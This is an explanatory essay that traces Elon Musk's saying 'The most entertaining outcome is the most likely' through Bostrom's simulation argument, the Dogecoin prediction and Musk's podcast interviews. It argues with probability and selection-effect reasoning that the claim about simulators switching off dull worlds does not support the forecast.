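# Elon Musk's saying "The most entertaining outcome is the most likely"

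## Musk's belief that we probably live in a simulation

Elon Musk posted the sentence "The most entertaining outcome is the most likely" on Twitter on 7 January 2021. By December, it was the title of Rickard's (2021) review of that year's meme stocks and crypto manias. Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He also co-founded OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company behind ChatGPT, in 2015, and in 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

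The saying is partly a joke, but Musk has also offered a rationale for it. When the Indian stockbroker and podcaster Nikhil Kamath interviewed him in November 2025, Musk called a close variant of it a "theory" and explained it by what "the gods or God of the simulation" would want to watch, according to the transcript in The Singju Post. He reasons that whoever runs simulations switches off the dull ones. This only makes sense if we live in a simulation, which Musk thinks is probably true. He was arguing for it in public almost five years before he posted the saying.

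The simulation hypothesis is the claim that the world we experience is a computer simulation run by someone else. Base reality is the world, if one exists, that nobody is simulating.

### Bostrom's three claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its modern form while he was a lecturer at Yale. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) assumes that consciousness does not need biological neurons, and that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail, for example down to the individual synapse. He takes this as given, on the grounds that most people who think about the matter accept something like it.

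Bostrom next estimates that simulating the mental lives of everyone who has ever lived, which he calls an ancestor-simulation, would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second using designs that engineers have already sketched, so an ancestor-simulation would take about a millionth of its capacity for one second. A civilization with such computers, which Bostrom calls "posthuman", could run vast numbers of these simulations using only a small fraction of its computing power.

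The rest is counting. Let p be the fraction of civilizations at our level that survive to become posthuman, q the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that an interested civilization runs. For every original history there are then, on average, pqN simulated ones, each with about as many people in it as the original. So the share of people who live in simulations is

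pqN / (pqN + 1)

Take some deliberately gloomy numbers. If one civilization in a hundred survives, one in a hundred of the survivors is interested, and each of those runs a million simulations, then pqN is 100 and the simulated share is 100/101, or about 99%. Getting the share below a half would require pq to be smaller than one in a million, and Bostrom expects N to be far larger than a million. Hence at least one of these must be true:

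1. Almost no civilizations at our level ever become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

If the first two are false, p and q are not tiny, N swamps them, and the third follows.

The argument still has to get from "almost everyone lives in a simulation" to "you almost certainly do". Bostrom supports this step with an example about a stretch of junk DNA that has no visible effects. If you know that 60% of people carry it, and you haven't had your genome sequenced, you should be 60% confident that you carry it. Likewise, if you know what share of people live in simulations and have no evidence about whether you do, your confidence that you do should equal that share.

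None of this shows which of the three claims is true. In 2003, Bostrom advised spreading one's belief roughly evenly among them. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to give a figure, and points out that a person can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis. He also notes that many people who accept the argument find it obvious which claim is true, but they pick different ones. He thinks many, if not all, of them are overconfident.

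Musk's conclusion is often wrongly attributed to Bostrom. Reporting on Musk in 2016, The Conversation wrote that Bostrom "drew the same conclusion in 2003". Bostrom is partly to blame, because he subtitled *The Simulation Argument*, the plain-language version of his argument, "Why the Probability that You Are Living in a Matrix is Quite High". In the text itself, he denies that the argument demonstrates this.

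### Musk's shorter version

Musk gave his own version of the argument on 1 June 2016 at the Code Conference, a technology conference in Rancho Palos Verdes, California, when the journalist Josh Topolsky asked him about simulation (The Washington Times, 2016). Musk replied that forty years earlier the state of the art in games was Pong, "two rectangles and a dot", and that now millions of people were playing together in photorealistic 3D. If games kept improving at any rate at all, even a thousandth of the present one, he argued, then within 10,000 years they would be indistinguishable from reality, and people would play them on billions of set-top boxes and PCs. It would seem to follow, he said, that "the odds that we're in base reality is one in billions" (Snopes, 2017). He had begun the same answer by offering the strongest argument for us "probably" being in a simulation, which is a much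 weaker claim than billions to one.

Teslarati's *Elon Musk suggests we might be characters in a computer game* reports that Musk then asked what was wrong with the argument, and Topolsky answered that it made sense. But the figure of one in billions does not make sense, because it comes roughly from comparing one base reality with billions of consoles, which assumes that somebody built the consoles. Musk went on to admit that perhaps nobody will, saying that either we create such simulations or civilization ceases to exist, and "Those are the two options". Suppose there is a one in ten chance that every civilization dies before it can build the consoles. If that happens, everybody lives in base reality, so the chance that we do is at least one in ten, no matter how many consoles there would be otherwise.

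He made the argument again on Joe Rogan's podcast on 7 September 2018, this time extending the time frame to a million years and lowering the rate of improvement to 0.1%. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said that either games become indistinguishable from reality or civilization ends, and "Therefore, we are most likely in a simulation." *We're Probably Living in a Simulation, Elon Musk Says* (Wall, 2018) also attributes the words "because we exist" to him, but in the transcript Rogan says them as he begins to object that perhaps we are still on the way to such simulations and nobody has built one yet. Musk immediately conceded the point, saying twice, "We could be in base reality."

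Rogan later pressed the same objection on Bostrom, whose FAQ calls it Joe's notorious "fourth option". Bostrom answers that nobody, simulated or not, can tell which generation they belong to. If everyone guesses that they came before the simulations, nearly everyone is wrong. This is a good answer, but it assumes that simulated people will eventually be the majority, and the first two of his three claims describe the ways in which that might not happen.

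### The option Musk leaves out

Musk's "two options" are the first and third claims on Bostrom's list, though his version of the first is narrower. Bostrom's version also covers civilizations that never become posthuman because they stay near our present level for a very long time or collapse into small primitive societies that go on indefinitely. Musk dismissed the first possibility in 2016, saying we were unlikely to enter "some multimillion-year stasis". That leaves catastrophe, which he treats mainly as a reason to hope that we are simulated. Bostrom partly shares this hope, because the first claim is less likely if the third is true. But he adds that simulators might shut a simulation down just before its inhabitants become posthuman, because simulating a posthuman civilization could take too much computing power. If so, our best hope is that the second claim is true.

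Musk drops the second claim. In both 2016 and 2018, he overlooked the possibility that advanced civilizations could run worlds like ours but choose not to. The omission makes sense given his model, the games industry, where people make more games whenever the hardware allows it. Bostrom suggests that advanced civilizations might ban ancestor-simulations because of the suffering inside them, or might lose interest in them. The simulations might have negligible scientific value to minds so far beyond ours, and such minds might regard recreation as a clumsy way of getting pleasure when they could stimulate the brain's reward centers directly. That last possibility would undercut the idea that the simulators want entertainment.

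Bostrom concedes that the second claim requires a lot. Virtually every advanced civilization, and virtually every individual with the means, would have to abstain from running such simulations, because a few enthusiasts could fill the universe with simulated people. Musk could have used this as an argument for leaving the option out, but he didn't. Bostrom still thinks the option deserves about a third of our belief.

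By 2019 Musk was taking the conclusion for granted, at least in conversation. At the end of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk* episode that year, Fridman, then a researcher at MIT, asked Musk what one question he would put to an artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human-level ability across tasks. According to Brown's *Elon Musk Reveals the One Question He Would Ask a Human-Level A.I*, Musk was silent for 14 seconds before he answered, "What's outside the simulation?"

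This is an odd question to ask a machine built inside the simulation. A very intelligent machine would reason better than we do, but it would have the same kind of evidence. Moments earlier, Musk had said that there might be no test to tell a simulation from the real world, and that a simulation could correct itself by pausing or restarting once an entity inside it found such a test. By 2025 he had become more careful about the odds. He told Kamath to think in probabilities, and when Kamath asked for a percentage, he said only that it was "pretty high".

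### Whether game characters have experiences

The argument from video games has a bigger problem than its arithmetic. When someone plays a game today, the only mind involved is the player's, so a billion consoles running perfect games would create a billion convincing worlds and no additional minds. If we are supposed to be the players, wearing headsets so good that we have forgotten about them, then each of us is still a person from outside the simulation. If we are supposed to be the characters, the characters must be conscious, and better graphics don't establish that. In the Kamath interview, Musk added that future characters would be "very deep" and that nobody would script their dialogue, but more sophisticated behaviour doesn't show that they would experience anything.

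Riccardo Manzotti, a philosopher at IULM University in Milan, goes further and rejects the idea of a simulated reality. He told Snopes that every real simulation is a physical thing, so a player who sees a monster is looking at the colours of a screen. "Nobody has ever perceived a simulated world," he said. The cognitive scientist Jim Davies answers him with the example of dreams, in which a world seems real and contains no evidence of the brain producing it. Dreams do show that a conscious being can mistake an unreal world for a real one, but the dreamer is a sleeping person, so they don't show whether a program could be conscious.

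Bostrom's assumption about minds is the better reply. If a fine-grained copy of a brain's computation has experiences, then a simulation that includes such copies has people in it, and they count. How much this helps depends on how plausible one finds the assumption. In its account of a later analysis, Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* cautions that there is little agreement even about what "consciousness" means. That analysis puts the odds that we live in base reality close to even, but the odds would overwhelmingly favor a simulation if humans ever learned to simulate conscious beings.

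Simulations with people in them would also have to be common. The Conversation objected that a lifelike simulation of one city would need a computer the size of a city. Bostrom had addressed this in 2003, arguing that the simulators need only produce what the inhabitants notice, and can fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope. That seems enough to show that large numbers of simulations are feasible, but not that anyone would run them, which is the second claim again. Most video games also differ from the ancestor-simulations in Bostrom's argument, because they are not careful reconstructions of their makers' history. He chose ancestor-simulations because the counting is most secure when the simulated people closely resemble the originals, and he says it is less clear whether the same reasoning covers observers of very different sorts.

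So Musk's version can be repaired, but only with Bostrom's premises, and anyone who borrows those has to take all three of his options.

### What a simulation would leave open

Even if we do live in a simulation, Bostrom thinks we should expect roughly the same things to happen tomorrow as we would otherwise. He argues that our best guide to how the simulators set up the world is ordinary empirical study of it, and that the hypothesis should not stop us from making plans and predictions as before. His advice in the FAQ includes brushing your teeth and getting enough sleep.

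The formula counts histories but has no term for what happens in them. If the simulators are historians who want to learn how civilizations like ours develop, they will want simulated elections, wars and market crashes to turn out as they would in base reality, so a dull result will be just as likely in the simulation as in base reality. Other simulators might want something else, and we can't tell from the three claims which kind we have.

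Bostrom comes closest to Musk's way of thinking in an FAQ entry titled "What if one is Elon Musk?" He suggests that a very prominent person may have an extra reason to suspect a simulation, because simulators might take more interest in world-historical figures than in the average person, and might run partial simulations in which only a few such people are conscious. He calls the epistemology here "murky". Even if the argument is right, it is only about who is likely to be in a simulation, not what is likely to happen to them there.

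By 2018, Musk was arguing that simulators would prefer interesting worlds. He told Rogan that games and films distill what is interesting about life, that an action movie takes a year of tedious filming and ends up two or three hours long, and that base reality is therefore probably boring by comparison. "Why would you make a simulation that's boring?" he asked. If we accept this too, our world is more interesting on the whole than the one outside it, but dull things can still happen in it. The saying claims that the most entertaining of the possible outcomes is the most likely. To support that, Musk needs some way for the simulators' tastes to affect which outcomes we see.

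## The 2021 post, the Dogecoin prediction and the Fridman interviews

Musk didn't explain why the most entertaining outcome would be the most likely. His post, as Rickard reproduces it, contains only the saying, without a full stop. Rickard shows no earlier post that Musk might have been replying to, and neither he nor the cryptocurrency reporters who later quoted variants of the saying traced it further back. January 2021 is therefore the earliest firm date for the wording, though Musk may have said it before.

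The sentence could mean that the most entertaining outcome will probably happen, or only that it is more likely than any other single outcome. If there are ten possible outcomes, the most likely might have a 15% chance, so it would fail to happen 85% of the time. Musk didn't say which he meant or who has to be entertained, but within a month he had an example.

### A joke as the currency of Earth

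Software engineers Billy Markus and Jackson Palmer launched the cryptocurrency Dogecoin in December 2013 to make fun of cryptocurrencies. Its mascot is the Shiba Inu dog from an internet meme. CoinDesk's *'A Good Thing': Elon Musk Says He's a Supporter of Bitcoin* (1 February 2021) quoted Musk as saying that it would be the most "entertaining and ironic outcome" if Dogecoin became the currency of Earth.

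On its own, this isn't a prediction. Musk was saying how funny something would be, and plenty of very funny things never happen. It becomes a prediction when somebody combines it with the saying:

1. The most entertaining outcome is the most likely.
2. The most entertaining outcome would be for Dogecoin to become Earth's currency.
3. So the most likely outcome is that Dogecoin becomes Earth's currency.

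Musk stated the first premise in January and the second a few weeks later, and left his followers to draw the conclusion. Many of them were buying Dogecoin. It cost about one cent when he posted the saying and about 70 cents on 8 May 2021, when he hosted the American comedy show Saturday Night Live. That day Fortune (2021) listed "Dogecoin boosterism" among his ventures, alongside self-driving cars and Mars rockets, and its first guess at a sketch for the show was "The Dogefather". The price fell by about a third during and after the broadcast.

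### Occam's razor and the irony version

In July 2021 Musk joined Jack Dorsey, then the head of Twitter, and the investor Cathie Wood at "The B Word", an online event about Bitcoin. According to CryptoPotato's *Elon Musk on Dogecoin*, he answered a question about Dogecoin's prospects by first citing Occam's razor, which he gave as "The simplest explanation is the most likely explanation." He then said that a friend, whom CryptoPotato does not name, had a version in which the most ironic explanation is the most likely. His own version replaced "ironic" with "entertaining", and he said that on this theory Dogecoin could become the world's leading cryptocurrency. He and the moderator were laughing, and CryptoPotato found it hard to tell whether he meant it.

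Occam's razor takes its name from William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century English friar, and is a little stricter than Musk's summary. When two explanations fit the evidence equally well, it recommends the one that assumes less. Probability theory gives some support for this, because for any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

If the kitchen light won't come on, "the bulb has gone" is at least as probable as "the bulb has gone and the landlord tampered with it", because the first is true whenever the second is. One explanation doesn't always include its rival like this, but the example shows why extra assumptions can make an explanation less probable.

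Nothing similar supports irony or entertainment, and probability counts against them, because good stories tend to need several unlikely things to happen together. For Dogecoin to become the currency of Earth, countries would have to give up their own money, replace it with a cryptocurrency, and choose Dogecoin. If each step had a one in ten chance once the previous ones had happened, which seems generous, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. Musk presented his version as a relative of Occam's razor, but the razor is a reason to doubt it.

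Musk's wording had also changed from outcomes in January and February to explanations in July, at least as CryptoPotato quotes him in July. An explanation is about something that has already happened, so there is usually evidence to check it against, while an outcome may still be in the future. He probably said "explanation" only to match Occam's razor, since he then applied the idea to the future of a coin. But the idea is much worse as a rule about explanations. An auditor who followed it would suspect elaborate fraud when a clerk had only mistyped a number. The claim about outcomes at least allows for something that steers events, a role Musk later gave to the simulators.

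The prediction had also shrunk, from Dogecoin becoming the currency of Earth to becoming the leading cryptocurrency. When Musk compared the coins seriously at the same event, he claimed even less. He thought Dogecoin's block size gave it a small advantage in transaction speed, but acknowledged that Bitcoin was addressing its slower speed through additions such as the Lightning Network, which handles payments outside the main ledger. He hoped that Bitcoin, Ether and Dogecoin would all prosper.

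### What became of the prediction

By the summer of 2022 a dogecoin cost less than ten cents again. By December 2026 Dogecoin had not become the currency of Earth or of any country, and Bitcoin was still the leading cryptocurrency. Musk had set no deadline, so strictly speaking the prediction can't be proven wrong, and it therefore gives the saying little support.

Dogecoin's buyers never priced it as though it were likely to replace the world's money. To do that, the coins would have to be worth tens of trillions of dollars in total. At their peak in May 2021, the roughly 130 billion coins in existence were worth about $90 billion, at 70 cents each. Even that price made sense only if the chance of Dogecoin becoming Earth's currency was well below one in a hundred.

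*AI's not all bad, right?*, which covers remarks Musk made by the spring of 2024, quotes him as calling Dogecoin his favourite cryptocurrency because it "has the best humor and has dogs". He added, "I'm not advising anyone to bet the farm on Dogecoin." This caution is consistent with the weaker reading of the saying, on which the most likely outcome may still have a low probability. He then said that the most ironic outcome would be for Dogecoin to become the global currency, but he again didn't claim that this was the most likely outcome.

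Dogecoin is the clearest test of the saying, because Musk named a particular outcome in advance, but it is not a good one, because he could influence the result. He had tens of millions of Twitter followers, and when he posted about the coin, people bought it and the price went up. In January 2022 Tesla began to accept it for some of its merchandise. If Dogecoin had overtaken Bitcoin, that would have shown that someone with Musk's wealth and audience can promote a coin successfully, not that fate favors entertaining outcomes. The coin's failure is somewhat more informative, since it fell far short even with his help.

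It is also too easy to decide afterwards which outcome was the most entertaining. Dogecoin crashing while Musk, its champion, was on a comedy show was arguably funnier than a continued rise would have been. An even more entertaining outcome came in January 2025, when the US government set up a cost-cutting body called the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, with Musk as its public face. Someone who likes the saying could count either of these in its favour, but neither was the outcome Musk had named in 2021. He had also promoted the DOGE name himself, so that joke did not come about by chance.

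### Rickard's list of the year's events

Other people used the line as a comment on the times. Rickard, who borrowed it for his title, wrote on 2 December 2021 that he wanted to record the year while it was fresh in his mind. He lists the rush to buy shares in the video game retailer GameStop, and the bankrupt car rental company Hertz, whose shares rose by more than 1,000%. At Sotheby's, 101 NFTs of cartoon apes sold for $24.4 million. A group of internet users raised $40 million to buy an original copy of the US Constitution, but lost the auction to Ken Griffin, head of Citadel, which had also been involved in the GameStop episode.

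He chose these events because they were memorable, so they aren't evidence of how often memorable things happen. On most days of 2021, most companies' share prices didn't change in a memorable way.

When Rickard turned to the future, he relied on instinct rather than his title. He felt that "this is the top" and that the optimism about crypto was too good to be true, though he then declined to make a forecast. His instinct was good. Bitcoin had peaked about three weeks earlier, and it lost roughly three quarters of its value over the following year. The same problem as before arises here, because the crash could also be called entertaining, at least by people who didn't own any Bitcoin.

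### What Musk said to Lex Fridman

People often attribute the saying to Musk's interviews with Lex Fridman. Episode 252 of Fridman's podcast appeared on 28 December 2021, almost a year after the post, so it can't be the origin. The sentence isn't in the episode's transcript, although the transcript is machine-generated and omits some short lines.

Fridman gave Musk a clear opportunity to use the saying when he asked whether Dogecoin might become the official currency of Mars. Musk instead talked about the speed of light. Mars is about four light minutes away at its closest and about twenty at its furthest, so computers on Earth and Mars couldn't keep a shared ledger synchronized if it added a new block every minute. Mars would need its own currency, he said, and the choice should be up to the Martians.

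Musk defended Dogecoin in the same way on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He saw some merit in the coin "even though it was obviously created as a joke", because it can handle more transactions than Bitcoin at lower fees. He also liked its inflation. People hoard a currency they expect to gain value, so one meant for spending should lose a little value over time. Dogecoin adds a fixed number of coins each year, about five billion. That is nearly 4% of a stock of 130 billion, and it will be nearly 2% once the stock has doubled. Musk thought this result, reached "just by accident", was better than anything else he had seen.

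In the February argument, Dogecoin's victory was the most entertaining outcome because the coin was a joke, and so, by the saying, it was also the most likely. In December, by contrast, Musk had to excuse the joke before he got to the coin's advantages.

He based his other forecasts in the episode on engineering too. He expected people on Mars within five to ten years and Tesla's cars to drive themselves in 2022. The Tesla forecast was much too optimistic, but he based it on drivers having to intervene less and less often, not on what would be entertaining.

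Musk also made a remark in this episode that helps explain why the saying seems true without appealing to fate or simulators, though he didn't connect it with the saying. He told Fridman that history looks like nonstop war and disaster because wars get written about, while "a normal year where nothing major happened doesn't get written about much". Most people were just farming and getting on with their lives. The same goes for the news and for Rickard's list. If dull outcomes are rarely recorded, the record will be full of entertaining ones, however rare they are in the world.

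Episode 400, from November 2023, is the more plausible source of the attribution. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* contains something close to the saying, but not the saying itself. Musk was explaining what would hold back AI. Computer chips were scarce at the time, but he expected the shortage to shift in about a year to electrical transformers, which change the voltage of a power supply. Power reaches a data centre at around 300,000 volts and the chips need less than one, and the companies that make the equipment weren't used to growing quickly. The neural networks behind chatbots such as Grok and ChatGPT are also called transformers, so the industry would be short of "transformers for transformers".

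Fridman remarked that somebody had a sense of humor. Musk agreed that "fate loves irony" and said that "an ironically funny outcome seems to be often what fate wants". This is closer to his friend's version about irony than to the saying, and "often" is a much weaker claim than "most likely". Musk predicted the shortage from the voltages and the state of the industry, not from the irony, and the shortage would have been just as likely if the two things had different names.

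Earlier in the episode, Musk had talked about why anyone would run a simulation, but he didn't connect that with fate's sense of humor. When Fridman asked him how the war in Ukraine would end, he predicted a truce close to the existing front lines, reasoning that whichever side attacked would suffer several times as many casualties as the defenders. Someone who trusted the saying would probably have predicted a more dramatic outcome than a stalemate.

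Episode 438, from August 2024, is a less likely source. It runs for more than eight hours, but Musk is present for only about the first hour and a half, and most of the rest is about Neuralink, his brain implant company. The podcast's outline lists chapters on telepathy, the collapse of empires and aliens, but none on simulation or fate. Musk Wiki's *Lex Fridman #438 (2024)*, a selection of quotations from Musk's part, doesn't include the saying. The closest it comes to a view of the universe is his "religion of curiosity". Musk may have mentioned the idea in passing, but neither source shows him discussing it at length.

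Musk returned to the saying in an interview with another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel. *Are We Living in a Simulation?*, a summary of a clip from that interview, quotes him: "If simulation theory is correct, the most interesting outcome is the most likely". He had replaced "entertaining" with "interesting", which is easier to satisfy, since a disaster can be interesting without entertaining anybody. He had also made the claim depend on the simulation hypothesis, and he went on to give a reason for the claim.

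## The argument that dull simulations are switched off

Musk's reason is that simulators switch off the worlds that bore them. He explained it three times in little more than two months: to Kamath in November 2025, to Katie Miller, a former adviser at DOGE, in December, and to Patel in February 2026. Together the three versions give this argument:

1. We live in a simulation, one of what Musk called "a very large number of simulations" when he spoke to Patel.
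2. Humans end simulations that bore them. "We stop those simulations that are not interesting," Musk told Kamath in The Singju Post's transcript.
3. Our simulators do the same. On The Katie Miller Podcast's *Doge, AI, Mars, and the Future of Humanity* (2025), Musk said "they're going to stop the simulation when it gets boring."
4. So "only the most interesting simulations will survive," as he put it in Patel's transcript.
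5. "Therefore the most interesting outcome is most likely," he told Miller.

Musk's argument applies only if we live in a simulation, so someone who thinks we live in base reality can accept its other steps without learning anything about the future.

The fourth step also doesn't follow from the third. A television network that cancels its least popular shows still broadcasts plenty of mediocre ones. Musk uses similar comparisons himself. He told Miller that we could be "an alien Netflix series" that continues only while the ratings are good, and he wondered with Patel whether somebody would keep paying our "cosmic AWS bill" (AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business). But people pay for many things that are only fairly interesting.

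### What SpaceX does with its simulations

The evidence for the second step comes from Musk's own companies. He had already compared simulators to SpaceX's engineers in 2023, but to make a different point. On his podcast, Lex Fridman suggested that the universe seems to have a master plan. Musk answered that there may not be one, because higher beings would run a simulation "to see what happens". SpaceX gets few chances to test a real rocket, so it simulates breaking the sound barrier, orbiting and the heat of reentry. "If we knew what happens, we wouldn't run the simulation," he said.

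This is a reason to start a simulation, but it fits badly with switching off the dull ones, because an engineer who wants to know how often a rocket fails also has to count the flights that go well.

In 2025 Musk told Miller that engineers pay no attention to a simulated flight in which everything goes right, and that a rocket that explodes immediately isn't interesting either. They test oddball situations to find the limits within which the rocket reaches orbit without exploding, and then try to keep the real rocket inside those limits. "Interesting" here means informative, and the simulations are meant to make the real launch uneventful.

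Musk also talks as if stopping a simulation, discarding it and ignoring it were the same thing, but they are very different for anyone inside. If engineers let a simulated smooth flight run to the end and then ignore the results, the simulated passengers have still had a smooth flight.

### How far selection can change the odds

Suppose the simulators really do switch off dull worlds. That produces a selection effect, a pattern that arises because something removed the other cases before anyone could observe them. Its size depends on two things, how common entertaining worlds were to begin with and how much better they survive:

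odds after selection = prior odds × (survival rate of entertaining worlds / survival rate of dull worlds)

If 10 of 100 simulations are entertaining, and the simulators keep 90% of the entertaining ones and 10% of the dull ones, 9 of each remain. The prior odds of 1 to 9, multiplied by the ratio of survival rates, which is 9, give even odds among the survivors. The entertaining share rises from 10% to 50%.

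If only one simulation in 100 is entertaining, the same survival rates make about 8% of the survivors entertaining. That is about eight times the original share, but a survivor is still probably dull. Entertaining worlds become the majority of survivors only if the ratio of their survival rate to that of dull worlds exceeds the prior odds against them, here 99 to 1. Musk could say that the simulators keep no dull worlds, which would make every survivor entertaining, but nothing he says about SpaceX or Netflix supports a rule that strict.

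The saying is also harder to defend because it is about the *most* entertaining outcome. Suppose an election has a 70% chance of a comfortable win, a 29% chance of a recount and a 1% chance of a tie that officials settle by drawing lots. If the simulators keep 10% of the worlds with a comfortable win, 50% of those with a recount and 90% of those with a tie, then about 31% of the surviving worlds have the comfortable win, 65% the recount and 4% the tie. The tie is still the least common result, even though it is the most entertaining and the simulators favour it most.

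These figures assume that we certainly live in a simulation. Suppose the chance is 50%, roughly the estimate in Scientific American. Nobody switches off base reality, so if we live there, the chance of an entertaining outcome stays at 10%. Even in the more favourable example, the overall chance of an entertaining outcome is then the average of 50% and 10%, which is 30%, so the dull outcome is again more likely.

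### Why switching off comes too late

These calculations all count only the simulations that are still running, so they overstate the case for Musk's saying. Simulators can't switch off a world for a dull outcome until that outcome has happened.

If 100 identical simulations reach the eve of an election, each with a 10% chance of an entertaining result, about 10 will get one. Suppose the simulators then switch off about 80 of the 90 dull ones. A voter on the eve should still be 90% confident of a dull result, because about 90 of the 100 copies of that voter will see one. A week later, about half of the voters who still exist remember an entertaining election. Their past looks more interesting than chance alone would have made it, but the next election still has a 10% chance of being entertaining.

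The same thing happens if 1,024 people toss coins and everyone who gets tails leaves the room. After ten rounds, about one person will be left. That person has tossed ten heads in a row and may feel that heads is more likely than tails, but the chance of another head is still one in two.

Musk partly acknowledges the problem when he says that it is "either that or annihilation". In the example with 10 entertaining worlds, the simulators end 82 of the 100, so the most likely outcome is annihilation. He can fairly conclude only that *if* we are still here next month, something interesting is more likely to have happened in the meantime, which doesn't help anyone who has to place a bet today.

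His comparison with Darwin suggests a way to repair the argument. Natural selection affects the next generation because survivors pass on their traits, and some worlds might also have lasting traits, such as reckless people or unstable politics. If simulators keep more of those worlds, the survivors would have more drama ahead of them. But their inhabitants could infer this from their own history, without knowing anything about simulators. If a quarter of their past elections had been entertaining, they could expect about a quarter of future ones to be. If anything, they should guess slightly lower, because worlds that had been unusually entertaining by chance were also more likely to be kept.

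Rewinding simulations doesn't help the argument either. While discussing time travel with Miller, Musk said that a simulation might work like a video game in which you "restore a saved game". Simulators could use this to replay an election until they liked the result. If each run had a 10% chance of an entertaining result, they would go through an average of nine dull results for every entertaining one, and the people in each run would live through its result.

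### Simulators who choose or intervene

The best reply is that simulators could choose starting conditions that lead to drama, or intervene along the way, rather than wait for a dull result. Musk came close to making this argument with Kamath. He said Tesla has plenty of data on straight roads in sunshine, so for its self-driving simulations it looks for heavy weather, a small winding road and two cars almost colliding head-on. A driver inside that simulation would be right to expect trouble, because Tesla put it there before the drive began.

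This solves the timing problem, but it is a different argument. It depends on simulators who can predict which worlds will be interesting and who choose to arrange them. If we grant that, the claim that they switch off dull worlds adds very little.

Choosing the starting conditions also doesn't guarantee that the most entertaining outcome is the most likely. Tesla's set-up makes an interesting drive likely, but the most interesting ending may still be unlikely, because the two cars could just swerve and carry on. The simulators would have to keep intervening to make the most entertaining outcome the most likely every time, and simulators who want "to see what happens" have a good reason not to intervene.

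Bostrom thinks simulators could intervene in a running simulation by patching inconsistencies, rerunning events from a save point or editing people's memories. But he has in mind simulators who want to stop us noticing anything odd, and they would intervene to make the world look more ordinary.

### Interesting to whom

Musk told Miller that "Most interesting is not what you want" but what would interest a third party, such as the aliens watching the series. He inferred the aliens' tastes from those of human filmgoers, who eat popcorn while soldiers blow each other up in a film about the First World War, but would walk out of a film in which everything was perfect and stayed that way. So war would interest the aliens, but the death of all humans would not, because "The show just ended."

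That is decent evidence about cinema audiences but much weaker evidence about beings who can simulate a planet, who may not want entertainment at all. *Our Reality*, a forum post about who might be simulating us, points out that history lacks a satisfying narrative arc and that its plotlines break off, which fits simulators gathering data better than simulators who want a story.

Simulators with other motives might switch off interesting worlds. Bostrom (2001) thought many simulations would probably end because simulating posthumans takes so much computing power. A world is probably at its most exciting when its inhabitants become posthuman, so on this rule the interesting worlds would be switched off first. Bostrom's FAQ describes another possibility, from the philosopher Preston Greene. If simulators want to learn how unsimulated civilizations develop, a simulation loses its value once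 its inhabitants find physical evidence that they live in one. The simulators might then shut it down, just after one of the most interesting discoveries its inhabitants could make.

Even if the simulators do want drama, Musk is as free as he was with Dogecoin to decide afterwards what counts as dramatic. Musk told Miller that stories usually rise in the first act, fall in the second and surge back in the third, and that Donald Trump's career did the same when he lost the 2020 election and won in 2024. On his theory, he said, this was the most likely outcome, and "It was inevitable." He said so thirteen months after the election. Had Trump lost again, the failed comeback of a fallen president would also have made a good third act, and Musk had allowed for that by adding that a drama ends sadly. (He had also helped, by spending more than a quarter of a billion dollars on the campaign.)

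In a fair test, people would list the possible outcomes of many events beforehand, and strangers would rank those outcomes by how interesting they are. We could then check whether the top-ranked outcomes happen more often than good forecasters expect. Musk asked Miller what the most interesting things that could happen now would be, but he didn't name one.

### Dull days and interesting news

Ordinary life is also a problem for the argument. Something that happens about once in ten years has a chance of roughly 1 in 3,650 on any given day. For selection to make it happen in most surviving versions of tomorrow, simulators would have to be thousands of times as likely to keep a world where it happens as one where it doesn't. Simulators that selective would have ended our world during one of its many uneventful centuries, unless they started it recently and invented its earlier history. If they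 tolerate uneventful centuries, their preference for entertaining worlds has little effect on what happens tomorrow.

Musk could answer that a good series has quiet episodes and that simulators judge the whole run. The answer seems right to me about television, but it abandons the saying, which is about particular outcomes.

Musk's remark to Fridman about uneventful years going unrecorded partly explains why the saying feels true. He gave another part of the explanation a minute after he described the theory to Miller. Asked about social media, he said that "anything that is very interesting will go viral on the Internet". Later in the interview he described his plan for Grok to read all of the roughly 100 million daily posts on X (formerly Twitter) and recommend those each user would find interesting.

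The formula for simulations also applies to social media feeds. Suppose one post in 1,000 describes something astonishing, and the algorithm is 999 times as likely to show you that post as any other. Half of what you see will then be astonishing, even though astonishing things happen no more often than before. This selection effect can occur without simulators, and Musk is more exposed to it than most people. He told Miller that he posts so often that others have used his posts to work out when he is asleep.

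Memory has a similar effect, since people retell the jokes that came true and forget the rest. Musk's life must add to the impression. After talking to Patel about rockets, chips, robots and solar power in space, he asked, "what are the odds that all these crazy things should be happening?" The odds that they would happen to any particular person are tiny. But among eight billion people somebody has to have the strangest life, and that person will probably doubt that it happened by chance.

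### Hanson's advice to be entertaining

The idea that simulators might get bored is much older than Musk's use of it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, took it up after reading an early version of Bostrom's paper. In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) guesses that our descendants will run some simulations for research but perhaps the vast majority for stories and entertainment. He asks how we should behave if we might be living in a simulation.

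His example is a party at the turn of the millennium, which someone in the future has ordered so they can attend. The simulation covers one building for one night. If the guest goes out into the street, the computer may erase the people at the party and replace them with people in the street. A simulated partygoer who wants to live should therefore discourage anyone from leaving and make sure everyone has a good time. The partygoer has no reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation includes neither.

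We don't know that we are at such a party, but Hanson thinks even a small chance of something like it should shift our choices a little. He recommends being "funny, outrageous, violent, sexy, strange, pathetic, heroic", keeping famous people interested in you, and caring less about the distant future, since the world is more likely to end soon. Even martyrdom might be worthwhile if it makes such a good story that other descendants want to simulate you too.

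Musk reaches the same advice ("we have one goal, keep it interesting"), and it follows from his premises better than his forecast does. If simulators end a world after it turns dull, the people in it can't infer that the next event will be interesting, but they do have a reason to make it interesting. Hanson does make one forecast, that our descendants are more likely than we would otherwise think to see the people and events around us as pivotal. He bases it on which people and periods simulators would choose to simulate, so it doesn't have Musk's timing problem.

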